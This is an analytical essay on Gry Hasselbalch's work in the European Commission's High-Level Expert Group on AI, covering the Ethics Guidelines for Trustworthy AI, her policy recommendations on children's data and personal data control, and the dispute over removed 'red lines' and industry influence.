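# Gry Hasselbalch and the EU High-Level Expert Group on AI

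## The expert group and how Hasselbalch came to it

Gry Hasselbalch is a Danish writer and scholar of data ethics who co-founded the think tank DataEthics.eu. From 2018 to 2020 she was a member of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 52 people appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, to advise it on AI. The group published its two main reports in 2019, the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April and the Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI on 26 June. "Trustworthy AI" was the group's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Neither report had legal force, but both came out before the Commission had proposed any law on AI, and five years before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024.

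Hasselbalch's share of the group's work is hard to determine, because the members adopted their reports collectively and most of the evidence for her part comes from her own writing.

### Why the Commission wanted advice

In October 2017 the EU's heads of government asked the European Commission for a European approach to AI. The Commission responded on 25 April 2018 with a strategy paper, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, much of it about investment. Private investment in AI in 2016 was roughly €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. The Commission wanted public and private investment in the EU to reach at least €20 billion by the end of 2020, and to exceed that every year for the following decade. It also wanted to prepare workers for the change and to secure "an appropriate ethical and legal framework", starting with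 ethics guidelines by the end of 2018.

Part of that legal framework already existed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, was due to apply from 25 May 2018, a month after the strategy. It gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone, and a right to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. The Commission argued that strict rules like these build trust, which would give Europe a competitive edge.

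In *Culture by design*, a 2020 article that draws on her membership of the group, Hasselbalch describes a "global AI race" in which the United States had moved first and China was following fast. Europeans were meanwhile reading about biased sentencing software in American courts and mass social scoring in China. Europe would compete with both countries by building its own values into the technology, an approach Hasselbalch calls a European "third way". She says those values were a minor matter in the April strategy and became central only through the work that followed. That slightly understates their place in the strategy, since the ethical and legal framework was one of its three stated aims.

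However, the official record supports her account of the general purpose. According to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018), the senior official who opened the meeting told members that Europe lagged behind the US and Asia in investment and had to shape AI "to its own purpose and values". When a member pressed for a focus on competitiveness, the Commission agreed and added that "AI cannot be imposed on us".

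### Who sat on it, and what they had to do

The European Commission had opened applications on 9 March 2018, some weeks before the strategy came out. In its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, it planned for a group of up to 30. It received nearly 500 applications and named 52 members on 14 June (*Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018).

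Applicants could apply as individuals, as representatives of an interest shared by several organisations, or as organisations. Those who applied in a personal capacity had to declare their interests. The Commission looked for experience in AI or a related field such as law, ethics, consumer protection or labour economics, and for English good enough for debate. It also sought a balance of gender, age and origin among the individuals. According to Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group's members came from 28 countries and 44% of them were women. Nathalie Smuha is a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, so hers is an insider's account too. The Commission filled vacancies from a reserve list, and by the end the group had 50 members, 23 of them from industry, according to an answer that the EU commissioner Thierry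 Breton (2022) gave to the European Parliament.

The expert group had to write two reports. The first was a set of guidelines for people who build, deploy or professionally use AI systems. The second was a set of recommendations for EU institutions and national governments on investment, skills and possible new laws. Members also had to steer the European AI Alliance, an online forum that anyone could join. The Commission was free to use or ignore the results. Smuha writes that it runs around 700 expert groups, none of which can make binding rules.

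Members were unpaid and bound by professional secrecy. They adopted texts by consensus and could attach a dissenting opinion. The minutes of the first meeting name several Commission officials but do not attribute remarks to individual members, which makes it difficult to trace any one member's influence from the official record.

### Two years of work

The group first met in Brussels on 27 June 2018, and Hasselbalch's name is on the attendance list. (Smuha gives 28 June, but the minutes and the Commission's earlier announcement both give the 27th.) Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, became chair. One working group handled the ethics guidelines and a second handled policy and investment.

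Members complained about the tight timetable. They had about six months to produce a draft and three more to revise it, while also writing a second report. The draft appeared on 18 December 2018. DataEthics.eu's *EC High Level AI Expert Group Publishes First Draft of Ethics Guidelines* gave the original deadline for comments as 18 January. The consultation ran until 1 February and drew over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018).

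The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* divided trustworthy AI into two components, an "ethical purpose" and technical robustness. The first grouped fundamental rights and existing regulation with ethical principles, and numerous commenters objected that this blurred ethics and law. Some saw a risk of ethics washing, the use of ethical debate to avoid or delay binding rules. In response, the group set up a small legal task force to go through the document, and the final version made lawfulness a separate component.

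After nine meetings all the members signed the guidelines, and nobody used the right to dissent. The signatures are only limited evidence of agreement, because the opening page included a statement that not every member necessarily agreed with every sentence. The Commission published a communication supporting the seven requirements on the day the guidelines came out. Smuha notes that expert groups' reports rarely receive that treatment.

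The practical part of the guidelines was a list of questions for checking an AI system. The group had planned to test it on a few real cases before publication but ran out of time, so it proposed a pilot. The pilot ran from 26 June 2019, the day the recommendations came out, to 1 December, and the European Commission extended the group's mandate by a year to allow for this work. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) reports that more than 350 stakeholders took part, and DataEthics.eu's *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* reports that the feedback included fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies.

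The group presented the revised list on 17 July 2020. Six days later it published its last report, on how its recommendations might work in healthcare, manufacturing and the public sector, and its mandate ended. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association and member of the group, announced the end of the mandate the same day in *High-Level Expert Group points to lack of skills, data and infrastructure* (2020). DataEthics.eu dates the end of the term to June 2020, a month too early.

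### How the guidelines work

The guidelines are based on what the group called the human-centric approach, the principle that human interests come before those of commerce, science or the state. The group derived it from human dignity and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and wrote that the human being enjoys a "moral status of primacy" in civil, political, economic and social life.

At the top level, the guidelines require trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical, and robust in both a technical and a social sense, since even a well-meant system can do damage. They give little space to the first component, lawfulness, because existing law already covers it, and concentrate on the other two.

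The first chapter sets out four ethical principles, which *Building trustworthy AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, explains in plain terms. Respect for human autonomy means leaving people a meaningful choice. Prevention of harm means neither causing harm nor making it worse. Fairness applies to both the outcome and the procedure, and explicability means that people affected by a decision can get an explanation of it.

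In the second chapter the group turned these principles into seven requirements. The glosses here draw on Smuha's account and on the slides of the group's vice-chair, O'Sullivan, in *The Work of the European Commission HLEG-AI*:

1. **Human agency and oversight:** people can still decide for themselves, and a human being supervises the system.
2. **Technical robustness and safety:** the system withstands attacks and errors, and there is a fallback plan for when it fails.
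3. **Privacy and data governance:** people control their own data, and nobody uses it to harm or discriminate against them.
4. **Transparency:** it is possible to trace and explain how the system reached a result.
5. **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system avoids unfair bias and works for people of differing abilities.
6. **Societal and environmental well-being:** developers take account of effects on the environment, society and democracy.
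7. **Accountability:** someone answers for the results, auditors can examine the system, and people it has wronged can get redress.

These can conflict. For example, a system for preventing terrorism may intrude on privacy. The final version therefore has a section on trade-offs, which the draft lacked. Organisations should weigh such conflicts case by case, but some rights, including human dignity, are absolute. Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not go ahead in that form. This is fairly strong language for a voluntary document, though the organisation that wants to build the system still makes the judgement.

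The third chapter is the assessment list, which turns each requirement into questions for a company or public body to ask about a particular system. The answers must vary with the system. In the group's own example, cited by the law-firm blog Inside Privacy (2019), a program that recommends music raises different concerns from one that proposes critical medical treatment. The revised list of 2020, known as ALTAI, is available as a document and an online tool. It remains a self-assessment, and organisations may use the parts they find relevant. After the third chapter, the guidelines give examples of what AI could do well, followed by a short set of "critical concerns", among them the tracking of individuals, the scoring of citizens and lethal autonomous weapons.

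### Hasselbalch before the group

Hasselbalch worked on children's use of the internet before she worked on AI. For about ten years she ran the Danish Media Council's national awareness centre on young people's safety online, part of Insafe, the European network of such centres. In those years she also took part in the UN's Internet Governance Forum and founded a network on privacy as a source of innovation. This account comes from the founders' page of DataEthics.eu, her own organisation.

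Hasselbalch co-founded DataEthics.eu in 2015 with, among others, Pernille Tranberg, a former investigative reporter, and Birgitte Kofod Olsen, a lawyer with a doctorate in data protection and biometrics. In 2016 Hasselbalch and Tranberg published *Data Ethics – The New Competitive Advantage*. The title is close to the argument the Commission made for the GDPR two years later, that treating personal data well is good for business. There is no sign that the Commission took the idea from the book, but Hasselbalch would probably have found the expert group's brief familiar after writing it.

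She also had some experience of writing rules. She was vice-chair of a working group on a standard for personal AI assistants at IEEE, the engineers' professional association. In March 2018, the month the Commission called for applicants, the Danish business ministry set up an expert group to draw up recommendations on data ethics. A professional profile, *Gry Hasselbalch*, lists her as a member of "the Danish government's first data ethics committee", which is evidently the same body. The biography that accompanies the European Commission's *Gry Hasselbalch* mentions the book, the doctorate and her term on the EU group, but not the Danish committee.

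Her doctoral research on data ethics and power overlapped with that term. *Culture by design*, from the same period, analyses the making of the EU's AI policy, including the expert group's work. Because she was a member of the group and had a stake in it, her account is valuable as testimony but needs checking against others where possible.

### "Let's talk about AI"

At the first meeting, the Commission urged members to write posts for the AI Alliance forum. Hasselbalch wrote one about the language people use to describe AI. She quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who described human beings as outdated software; the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said AI might take off on its own and supersede us; and Google's co-founder Larry Page, who said AI would be the ultimate search engine. She argues that each description leaves people powerless, because outdated software obviously needs an update,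 a superior machine has already won, and a company's product is a trade secret and none of the public's business.

She proposes instead treating AI as "manmade data processing systems" that people can manage and direct, and as a shared good in society. She sees humans as different because they have will, intuition and consciousness, and she sees no point in talking about replicating those qualities before science understands them. This bears on the question that divided the expert group most, which was whether to include the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning machines able to learn any intellectual task a human can. Members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting before the guidelines. The post suggests Hasselbalch leaned towards the sceptics, but it isn't evidence of what she said in the group's meetings.

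She then suggests what societies might ask for, including non-profit AI, systems that citizens own and control, and a law requiring AI systems always to identify themselves as AI. Finally, she suggests that there are areas "where AI should play no role", which she calls red lines, but she does not name any.

The forum gives no date for the post, but a University of Copenhagen record dates *Let's talk about AI* (2018) to 10 October 2018. Hasselbalch explains there that she wrote it in connection with the group's meeting in Helsinki on 8 and 9 October, as an update of a talk and post from the year before. Her think tank's site, DataEthics.eu, dates the earlier post, *Let's talk about AI* (2017), to 19 October 2017.

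In 2017, eight months before the group existed, DataEthics.eu's *Let's talk about AI* already described AI as a man-made system that people can direct. The 2018 version added practical suggestions and a sentence about red lines. By then, the group's members had discussed at their June meeting whether limits on uses such as military AI were desirable. Hasselbalch may have held the view for years or sharpened it while working with the group, and the dates are consistent with either.

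## What Hasselbalch argued for in the two reports

The contribution Hasselbalch claims most directly is the word "Trustworthy" in the title of the guidelines. In an endnote to *Culture by design*, she writes that the group changed its working title from "Trusted AI" to "Trustworthy AI" at her suggestion, which followed a conversation with Sille Obelitz Søe, a philosopher of information at the University of Copenhagen. The second report also has "Trustworthy AI" in its title, so if she is right, the phrase in both titles came from her suggestion.

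### From "Trusted" to "Trustworthy"

Documents from meetings of the group, officially abbreviated AI HLEG, narrow the date of the change from "Trusted AI" to "Trustworthy AI" down to a period of less than six weeks. The slides for the AI HLEG's *First Workshop* (2018) on 20 September 2018 were headed "Draft AI Ethics Guidelines for Trusted AI". The slides that the AI HLEG (2018) used in Helsinki on 8 and 9 October had the same title. On 8 November the AI HLEG still had a subgroup on the "Implementation of Trusted AI". Members were due to agree on a draft on 13 and 14 December, and the European Commission published it on 18 December with "Trustworthy AI" in the title.

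The new word, "trustworthy", was already in use in Brussels. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, scheduled a workshop there for 18 September on "Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence", according to Digital Watch's *Stakeholder Workshop* (2018). At the expert group's workshop two days later, some experts said they preferred "trustworthy" to "trusted" because people have to demonstrate good results from AI, and those results will then generate trust. The European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018) does not name these experts. They may not have been members of the group, since the participants also included observers, people on the reserve list and a few outside experts.

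Hasselbalch may have been one of these experts, or she may have made her proposal later, when the group was settling the text. The official record confirms the date of the change and shows that the idea had support, but only her endnote connects the decision to her.

She also writes that the group accepted the change because members had concluded that it wasn't enough for people to trust AI, and that the EU had to build trustworthiness into the "technology culture" of the people who make it. As evidence, she quotes a sentence from the September workshop report about the need for an ethical mindset at each stage of the process. That sentence begins with "Trusted AI", so the idea evidently predates the new title, which describes it more accurately.

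### Why trust is not enough

The endnote cites an essay by Hasselbalch and Søe (2019), *Why trust in AI is not enough*, for the argument itself. DataEthics.eu published the essay on 3 September 2019, almost nine months after the draft with the new title, so the published version cannot have persuaded the group. A version probably existed by 11 January 2019, because several links on the page still contain an email filter's time stamps from that date, but that is still three weeks after the draft came out. The essay is therefore better evidence of what Hasselbalch thought about the word than of what she told the other members in 2018.

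Hasselbalch and Søe begin by describing trust as an attitude towards others, like hope or belief. Someone who trusts another person thinks well of them and accepts the risk of betrayal. The key question is therefore when trust is warranted, which can't be determined from the attitude alone. People may trust a company because it is good at public relations, or because its gadget is so convenient that they never question it.

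Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of people who are both competent to do what others trust them to do and committed to doing it. A doctor who is kind but badly trained is not trustworthy, nor is one who is brilliant but corrupt. Trust in someone who meets both conditions is justified and carries less risk of betrayal.

A company can achieve "trusted AI" by changing what the public thinks, whereas "trustworthy AI" requires it to change its own practices, design and business model. The essay therefore calls for accountability and for the enforcement of human rights, data protection and antitrust law while companies are still designing their systems. It also defends distrust. Some distrust is just fear of the new, but some exposes bad practice to public scrutiny, and the two authors credit it with prompting new ideas about how to run the internet.

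Their first example is Google DeepMind, an AI company that had worked with British hospitals. They write that people trusted it with their health data, and link to a Guardian story of 14 November 2018 about the transfer of DeepMind's health work to Google. The essay has only one sentence on the case, but the two conditions show what was at issue. Critics of the transfer could accept DeepMind's competence and still doubt its commitment, because it had earlier given assurances that it would keep patients' data separate from Google. Patients' trust did not show whether those assurances would last. Anyone assessing trustworthiness would have asked at the start what would hold the company to them if its owner changed its plans.

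The example is a little awkward, though, because the hospitals passed on the records and most patients never decided to trust DeepMind. Facebook, the essay's other example, fits better because its users had signed up themselves before the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on millions of them.

### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and fellow member of the expert group, objected that only people, not machines, can be trustworthy. Later philosophers have developed the point by separating trust from reliance. A bridge that collapses may kill the people relying on it, but it hasn't betrayed them. On this view, an AI system can be reliable or unreliable, but calling it trustworthy treats a product like a moral agent.

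The essay's own definitions support the objection. Hasselbalch and Søe say that trust involves the possibility of betrayal and that trustworthiness requires commitment. Software can be competent at a task, but it is hard to see how it could be committed to anything. They answer that trustworthiness is a property of people which "might also be delegated to technology and systems", but they don't explain how the delegation works. The most plausible reading is that developers' commitments can shape a design, as when engineers build a system that collects no more data than it needs, though the commitment still belongs to the engineers.

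The two authors give a better reply when they go on to say that the developers and companies behind AI must be trustworthy too. Participants in the September workshop had made similar points. Some said that trust concerns the application of AI, since AI is "but a tool", and the European Commission recorded the view that trusted AI would ultimately be about "trusted entities and organisations". The December draft listed several things people need to trust, including the technology ("through the way it is built and used"), the laws that govern it, and the business and public governance models behind it. According to Smuha, the final version requires the actors and processes involved, as well as the systems, to be lawful, ethical and robust.

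The group's answer to Metzinger's conceptual point was that "trustworthy AI" is shorthand for trustworthy people, rules and organisations. The shorthand still poses a practical problem, because a company can put the phrase on a product much more easily than it can demonstrate its own commitment, and customers will see the product first. Hasselbalch was closer to Metzinger about machines than the word "delegated" suggests. In her 2018 post for the AI Alliance, she had insisted that AI systems are man-made and that will and consciousness are human.

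Another difficulty for her argument is that the group adopted her word without giving up the older, economic reason for wanting trust. The essay scorns the idea that "trust is profit", yet the December draft, under the new title, justified trustworthiness largely by its effect on sales and adoption. The draft warned that unless AI was "demonstrably worthy of trust", citizens and consumers might be slow to take it up, and Europe would lose much of the economic and social benefit. The group's stated aim was a climate favourable to innovation and uptake. Hasselbalch and Søe thought distrust might well be justified, while the draft presented it mainly as an obstacle.

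### Opportunities as ethical problems

The same draft stated that "on the whole, AI's benefits outweigh its risks". Smuha reports that people in both the public consultation and the group itself disagreed about the document's tone, with some finding it too negative and others too optimistic.

By her own account, Hasselbalch was on the side of caution. On the day the final guidelines came out, she wrote in *A human centric approach to AI* that she had stressed in her input that "any AI opportunity is always also an ethics problem to solve". She asked whether praising AI's opportunities in simple terms also promotes a model of society based on prediction and control. She thought a society might choose that model, but that it should at least notice it was making an ethical choice.

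Hasselbalch argues that the benefits and risks of AI often come from the same function. In those cases, a developer can't simply keep the benefits and remove the risks. *Culture by design* mentions European authorities that were experimenting with AI to trace vulnerable children. Such a system can help a family early only by monitoring it, along with many families that need no help.

The final guidelines only partly follow her argument. Their closing examples present opportunities first and critical concerns afterwards, although she wanted to keep the two together. However, the seven requirements apply to promising uses of AI as well as worrying ones, which is probably what Hasselbalch meant when she summed up trustworthy AI as "no opportunities without implemented ethics". She thought the group had struck a balance between the interests involved. The second report was still optimistic and,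 as Hasselbalch quotes it, predicted that adopting AI could boost growth in European economic activity by close to 20% by 2030.

### The recommendations she worked on most

The second report contains 33 recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. In *EU High Level Expert Group on AI launches policy recommendations*, published the same day as the report, Hasselbalch (2019) named four areas she had put particular effort into. She worked on them as a contributor, and the Helsinki slides don't list her among the rapporteurs, the members who led the drafting of each part of the two reports. In November the chairs told every member to join the core writing teams of two subgroups, but the slides don't record who joined which.

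The subjects Hasselbalch cared about had room for a committed volunteer. According to the AI HLEG slides from October, too few members had shown interest in the parts on the public sector and on citizens, and the public sector part was crucial.

**Investment in trustworthy AI.** Hasselbalch's first concern was that the guidelines would have no effect without money and policy behind them. AI ethics "doesnt come in a bottle", she wrote, and nobody can simply inject it into a system. She wanted investment in technical means of complying with the GDPR, such as better anonymisation. She also wanted funding for ethical and social impact assessments, training for companies and their staff, education for the public and policymakers, legal reform and research.

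She contrasted the group's work with the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which 42 countries had adopted. She said the EU guidelines differed because they had "an actual framework for enforcement and implementation", and cited their basis in European fundamental rights law, the pilot of the assessment list, and the new recommendations. "Implementation" is fair, but "enforcement" is an overstatement. Courts can enforce fundamental rights with or without the guidelines, the pilot was voluntary, and the recommendations were only advice.

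Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High Level Working Group on AI* confirms that the report called for significant new investment in this area. It also notes a proposal that policymakers consider making a trustworthy AI assessment mandatory for systems that could significantly affect human lives, which would have given the guidelines more force.

**Personal control of data.** Recommendation 18.6, as Hasselbalch quotes it, calls for mechanisms to protect personal data and for "individuals to control and be empowered by their data". Her reason was that AI learns and decides from data, so many ethical problems with AI begin as problems about data. Companies and public institutions know far more about individuals than individuals know about them, and she wanted a technical infrastructure to correct the imbalance. She had in mind services that let people manage their own data and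 decide who may use it. People might donate some of their data, or use it to get personalised medicine or financial advice. She pointed to MyData, a network of entrepreneurs, activists, researchers and public agencies, and to Solid, a software project.

Hasselbalch presents the recommendation as a call for an active strategy on an infrastructure of this kind, but the sentence she quotes mentions only "mechanisms". A government could follow it by doing much less than she wanted. The group also wanted data to be available for AI, and its report called data "an indispensable raw material for developing AI". Hasselbalch acknowledges the conflict in *Culture by design*. She says part of the group's solution was to concentrate on AI services between businesses, which can often use non-personal data. That does not resolve the conflict for consumer services, which depend on data about people.

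Individual control also has a limit. Participants at the September workshop observed that an application can be excellent for the person using it and still damage "collective dimensions of society". Someone who freely shares data may help a company draw conclusions about people who have shared nothing.

**A childhood without monitoring.** Hasselbalch's influence is easiest to see in Recommendation 4.1, which proposes a European strategy for better and safer AI for children, modelled on the EU's existing strategy for a better internet for children. Insafe, her former network, was part of that earlier strategy. She says she raised the issue herself, which is believable given her career, although no other member is on record confirming it.

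She argues that most adults grew up with few records of their development, whereas companies and public authorities now turn childhood into data. She accepts that AI can help personalise learning and include disabled or marginalised children, but thinks the risks far outweigh the benefits without a thorough ethical assessment. During her years with Insafe, she watched Facebook, Microsoft and Google move into education, not always openly. She recounts how a headmaster sent a teacher on a "free" training course that turned out to be a full day of marketing for a new online tool. In her view, most teachers cannot know what profiles such tools create of their pupils, or for whose benefit. She also worries about public authorities, because some use pupils' data to check up on families.

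Under the recommendation, childhood should be "untouched by unsolicited monitoring, profiling and interest invested habitualisation and manipulation". On reaching adulthood, people should get a "clean slate" of any public or private storage of data about them, and formal education should be free from commercial and other interests. This is much more specific and demanding than 18.6. Read literally, the clean slate would cover vaccination records and exam results, which most young adults would want kept. The passage that Hasselbalch quotes makes no exceptions, so lawmakers acting on it would have to decide which records to erase.

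**A research network.** The last of the four, recommendation 16.6, calls for "a cross-cutting network focused on Trustworthy AI" across European universities and research institutions. Hasselbalch says she supported this over a single centre. That is a smaller claim than the one she makes about children. In the month the report came out, she followed a Twitter discussion about a very large investment in one centre for ethics research. She thought the institution was credible but shared some of the concern about the investment, because concentrating resources can also concentrate power over which ideas get attention.

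She also wanted people from outside philosophy involved, arguing that ethical thinking belongs to law, the humanities and the social sciences too. The network, in her view, should study the technology, culture and power relations around AI as well as its ethics. Hasselbalch comes from the humanities and does not consider herself a traditional ethicist, so this was partly a case for researchers like her. It is still a reasonable case, since a philosopher would have needed to know something about contracts, databases and who owned DeepMind to judge whether patients could rely on the company's promises.

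## The dispute over red lines and industry influence

In April 2019, Hasselbalch thought the negotiation of the guidelines had been a success. That month, two other members of the expert group told journalists that industry had removed the red lines, which they considered the most important part of the text. The red lines were uses of AI that Europe should rule out whatever their benefits. The final guidelines list "critical concerns" instead, and the members disagreed about whether this changed the substance or only the label.

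### The charge

*No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, gives the fullest early account, most of it from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining what nobody in Europe should do with AI. They organised several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, Chinese-style citizen scoring, automated face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members then pushed the group to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Neither that term nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version.

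Metzinger later said in EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) that the chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, had told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. He also said industry representatives had threatened to leave if the word stayed in.

Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, as one of the people responsible. She told Klöver and Fanta that Bonefeld-Dahl had played down the risks of AI and made sure the term "red lines" was removed. DIGITALEUROPE's members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. In EUobserver, she defended the group's membership as "very diverse" but did not address the red lines.

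The account of the ultimatum depends on Metzinger's word, and both he and Pachl were on the losing side. There is better evidence that the group had once drafted red lines. Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* describes an earlier, leaked draft with a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", which listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". Haggstrom (2019), a Swedish mathematician who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not use, was also disappointed with the result. His account confirms that Metzinger made the effort but does not show who blocked it.

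In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger described the guidelines as a case of ethics washing and argued that governments as well as companies used ethical debate to put off regulation. There is some support for this in the group's decision in November 2018 to suspend its discussion of laws because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. Klöver and Fanta point out that the delay suited DIGITALEUROPE, which saw little need for stricter rules. However, the tight deadline alone could explain the suspension.

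In an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls the guidelines a compromise he is not proud of, but still the best document in the world on the subject. He complained that good voluntary guidelines could serve as an excuse for not having binding rules.

### Counting the members

According to Klöver and Fanta, 23 of the 52 members came from companies and three from trade associations, which gave industry half the seats. They counted four ethicists and ten representatives of consumer or civil rights groups.

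Other counts differ somewhat. Breton's official figure for the end of the mandate was 23 industry members out of 50. EUobserver counted 26 business representatives, 21 academics, three public agencies and six civil society organisations. Its total is 56, probably because it included both members who left and their replacements. Industry's share is between 44% and 50% on any of these figures. The number for civil society is much less certain because it depends on how one classifies people like Hasselbalch, who had co-founded a think tank and was also a doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen.

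The group worked by consensus, so a bloc with half the seats did not need a majority. If about 20 members had walked out, the Commission would have had no credible report to publish.

Pachl thought the group "too industry-dominated" and gave the software company SAP as an example. SAP had an employee in the group and belonged to DIGITALEUROPE, and Ala-Pietilä sat on its supervisory board. The group had no academic expert on data protection. Thiébault Weber, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation, told EUobserver that his organisation got in only after one of its member unions gave up a seat. He also complained that nobody knew the selection criteria. His complaint is only partly fair, because the Commission had published what it was looking for in its call for applications, though it had not published how it chose 52 people from nearly 500. EUobserver reports that, according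 to internal documents, the original plan was for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones.

A Commission spokesperson defended the choice of members, citing their broad expertise and diverse views, and said there were few ethicists because the work was not only about ethics. The group's second report did go beyond ethics, but its first was a set of ethics guidelines.

### Funding ties

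EUobserver also found that at least nine of the group's academics and civil society representatives belonged to institutions with funding ties, often worth millions of euros, to large technology companies. These institutions included the technical universities of Munich, Vienna and Delft.

Two members had closer ties to industry. The philosopher Luciano Floridi ran a laboratory at Oxford that received money from Google and Microsoft. He also declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles he published while in the group. Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both denied any conflict of interest. Renda said Google had no part in his selection and never interfered in his work.

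Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, told EUobserver that funding can matter even if nobody changes their mind, because critics of the industry are less likely to apply for posts it pays for. Its sympathisers then become over-represented among the experts governments consult. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how any particular member behaved. Sabine Köszegi worked at the Technical University of Vienna, one of the institutions on the list, but she was among those who objected when Google's representative proposed copying part of the company's ethics guidelines into the group's text. Access Now, a digital rights organisation in the group, also took money from technology companies. Its analyst Daniel Leufer said it had nevertheless criticised the dominance of industry and pushed for regulation and red lines.

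The public cannot check whether members declared such ties. The Commission refused EUobserver's request for the experts' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data.

### Hasselbalch's answer

Hasselbalch replied to the charge of ethics washing on 26 June 2019, the day the group published its recommendations. She wrote that the contested areas were not "removed from the guidelines last minute". They had a new title, and the item on AI consciousness had moved to a footnote. She had never cared much whether the heading was "red lines" or "critical concerns" as long as the areas were included.

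She had herself argued against including AI consciousness because she thought it drew attention away from existing problems, such as mass citizen scoring, and because she believed that only humans can be conscious. The first reason is about priorities, and someone who thought machine consciousness possible could still accept it. The second would settle the matter if it were true, but she doesn't argue for it. The concern in the December draft was that conscious machines, if built, might suffer in large numbers. The group acknowledged there that no theory of consciousness was widely accepted, which makes confidence hard to justify on either side.

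Hasselbalch also objected to the idea of a clean split between industry and civil society. In April she called it very simplistic because both camps contained competing interests, and in June she added that states and individuals also have their own interests to push. Details from her critics' accounts support her. Bergmann, who helped to draft the red lines, worked for a company. Floridi and another academic, Virginia Dignum, threatened to withdraw unless the long-term risks were removed, and Hasselbalch sided with them against Metzinger on that question. However, every opponent of the term "red lines" whom Metzinger or Pachl identified came from industry, so the split may describe that dispute even though it does not describe the group as a whole.

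"No more secrecy," Hasselbalch wrote in April, asking for openness about how ethics bodies select their members and whose interests shape the text. She presented this as a lesson from "other ethics initiatives" and did not directly accuse her own group, though its members were bound to professional secrecy. She worried that people in power might abuse the mostly honest work of such groups.

She still called the negotiation a success because, after two decades of internet business, all the parties had agreed to put the human being back at the centre. That is a modest test, since no company had much to lose by accepting the principle, whereas a list of forbidden products could have cost some of them money.

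### What changed between the drafts

The draft that the European Commission published on 18 December 2018 already used the heading "critical concerns", so the members had dropped "red lines" before the public consultation, almost four months before the final version. The table compares the five concerns in that draft with the April guidelines.

| Concern | December 2018 draft | April 2019 guidelines |
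|---|---|---|
| Identification | Unless existing law or core values clearly justify it, assume people have not consented | Existing law must clearly justify it; where consent is the legal basis, it must be meaningful and verified |
| Covert AI | People always have to know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine | People should always know this when they interact directly |
| Citizen scoring | Large-scale moral scoring by public authorities endangers freedom and autonomy; developers should offer an opt-out | The warning also covers private actors; any scoring needs a clear justification; an opt-out where possible, otherwise a way to challenge the score |
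| Autonomous weapons | Support for the European Parliament's resolution, with a remark that such weapons can reduce collateral damage | Support for the same resolution, without that remark |
| Long-term risks | Artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving general AI, with a note explaining each | A short paragraph asking for regular assessment, with the examples in one footnote |

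Hasselbalch is right that all five subjects survived. Klöver and Fanta write that the section on long-term risks "disappeared completely", though a paragraph remained. The group deleted nearly all of the section's content, including the explanations of why self-improving systems might drift away from human values and why conscious ones might suffer. According to the new footnote, many members thought such scenarios unrealistic. Hasselbalch's remark about a footnote on consciousness is correct but understates how much was cut.

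Of the other four passages, the one on covert AI became slightly weaker, the one on identification lost its useful default assumption that nobody has consented, and the one on scoring became stronger in most respects. The group kept its position on weapons. Petitjean notes in *"Prudent" guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* that the Parliament's resolution supported a binding international instrument to ban them, so the weapons passage is the closest the final text comes to a red line.

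The largest loss came earlier, between the leaked draft and the December one. The leaked draft listed uses that should not happen in the EU. The December draft changed more than the title. In it, the members reported that they could not agree how far the same kinds of use were a concern at all, and asked the public for its view. In the April version, the concerns moved from the first chapter, on ethical purpose, to a place among examples after the third.

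Metzinger overstated his case too when he told Klöver and Fanta that the document had no non-negotiable principles left. The guidelines still treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, but they no longer list non-negotiable uses. The difference matters because a company that wants to sell a scoring system can endorse human dignity and decide for itself that its product respects it.

### Recommendation 29.3

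In April Hasselbalch had already written that mass scoring and autonomous weapons needed more than an ethics guideline, and that Europe "needs to draw a line" in several areas. She compared this with the EU's refusal to fund certain kinds of genetic research, and suggested also examining technology that merges the human brain with AI.

According to her June post, she then raised all the critical concerns again while the group was finishing its recommendations, and added some new ones "vocally and in writing". She says the recommendations included them all. No other member has confirmed her part in this, but she could point to recommendation 29.3, which uses the lost term in calling for a standing dialogue with affected stakeholders "to define red lines" and to discuss applications that might cause unacceptable harm. She says it refers to possible prohibition.

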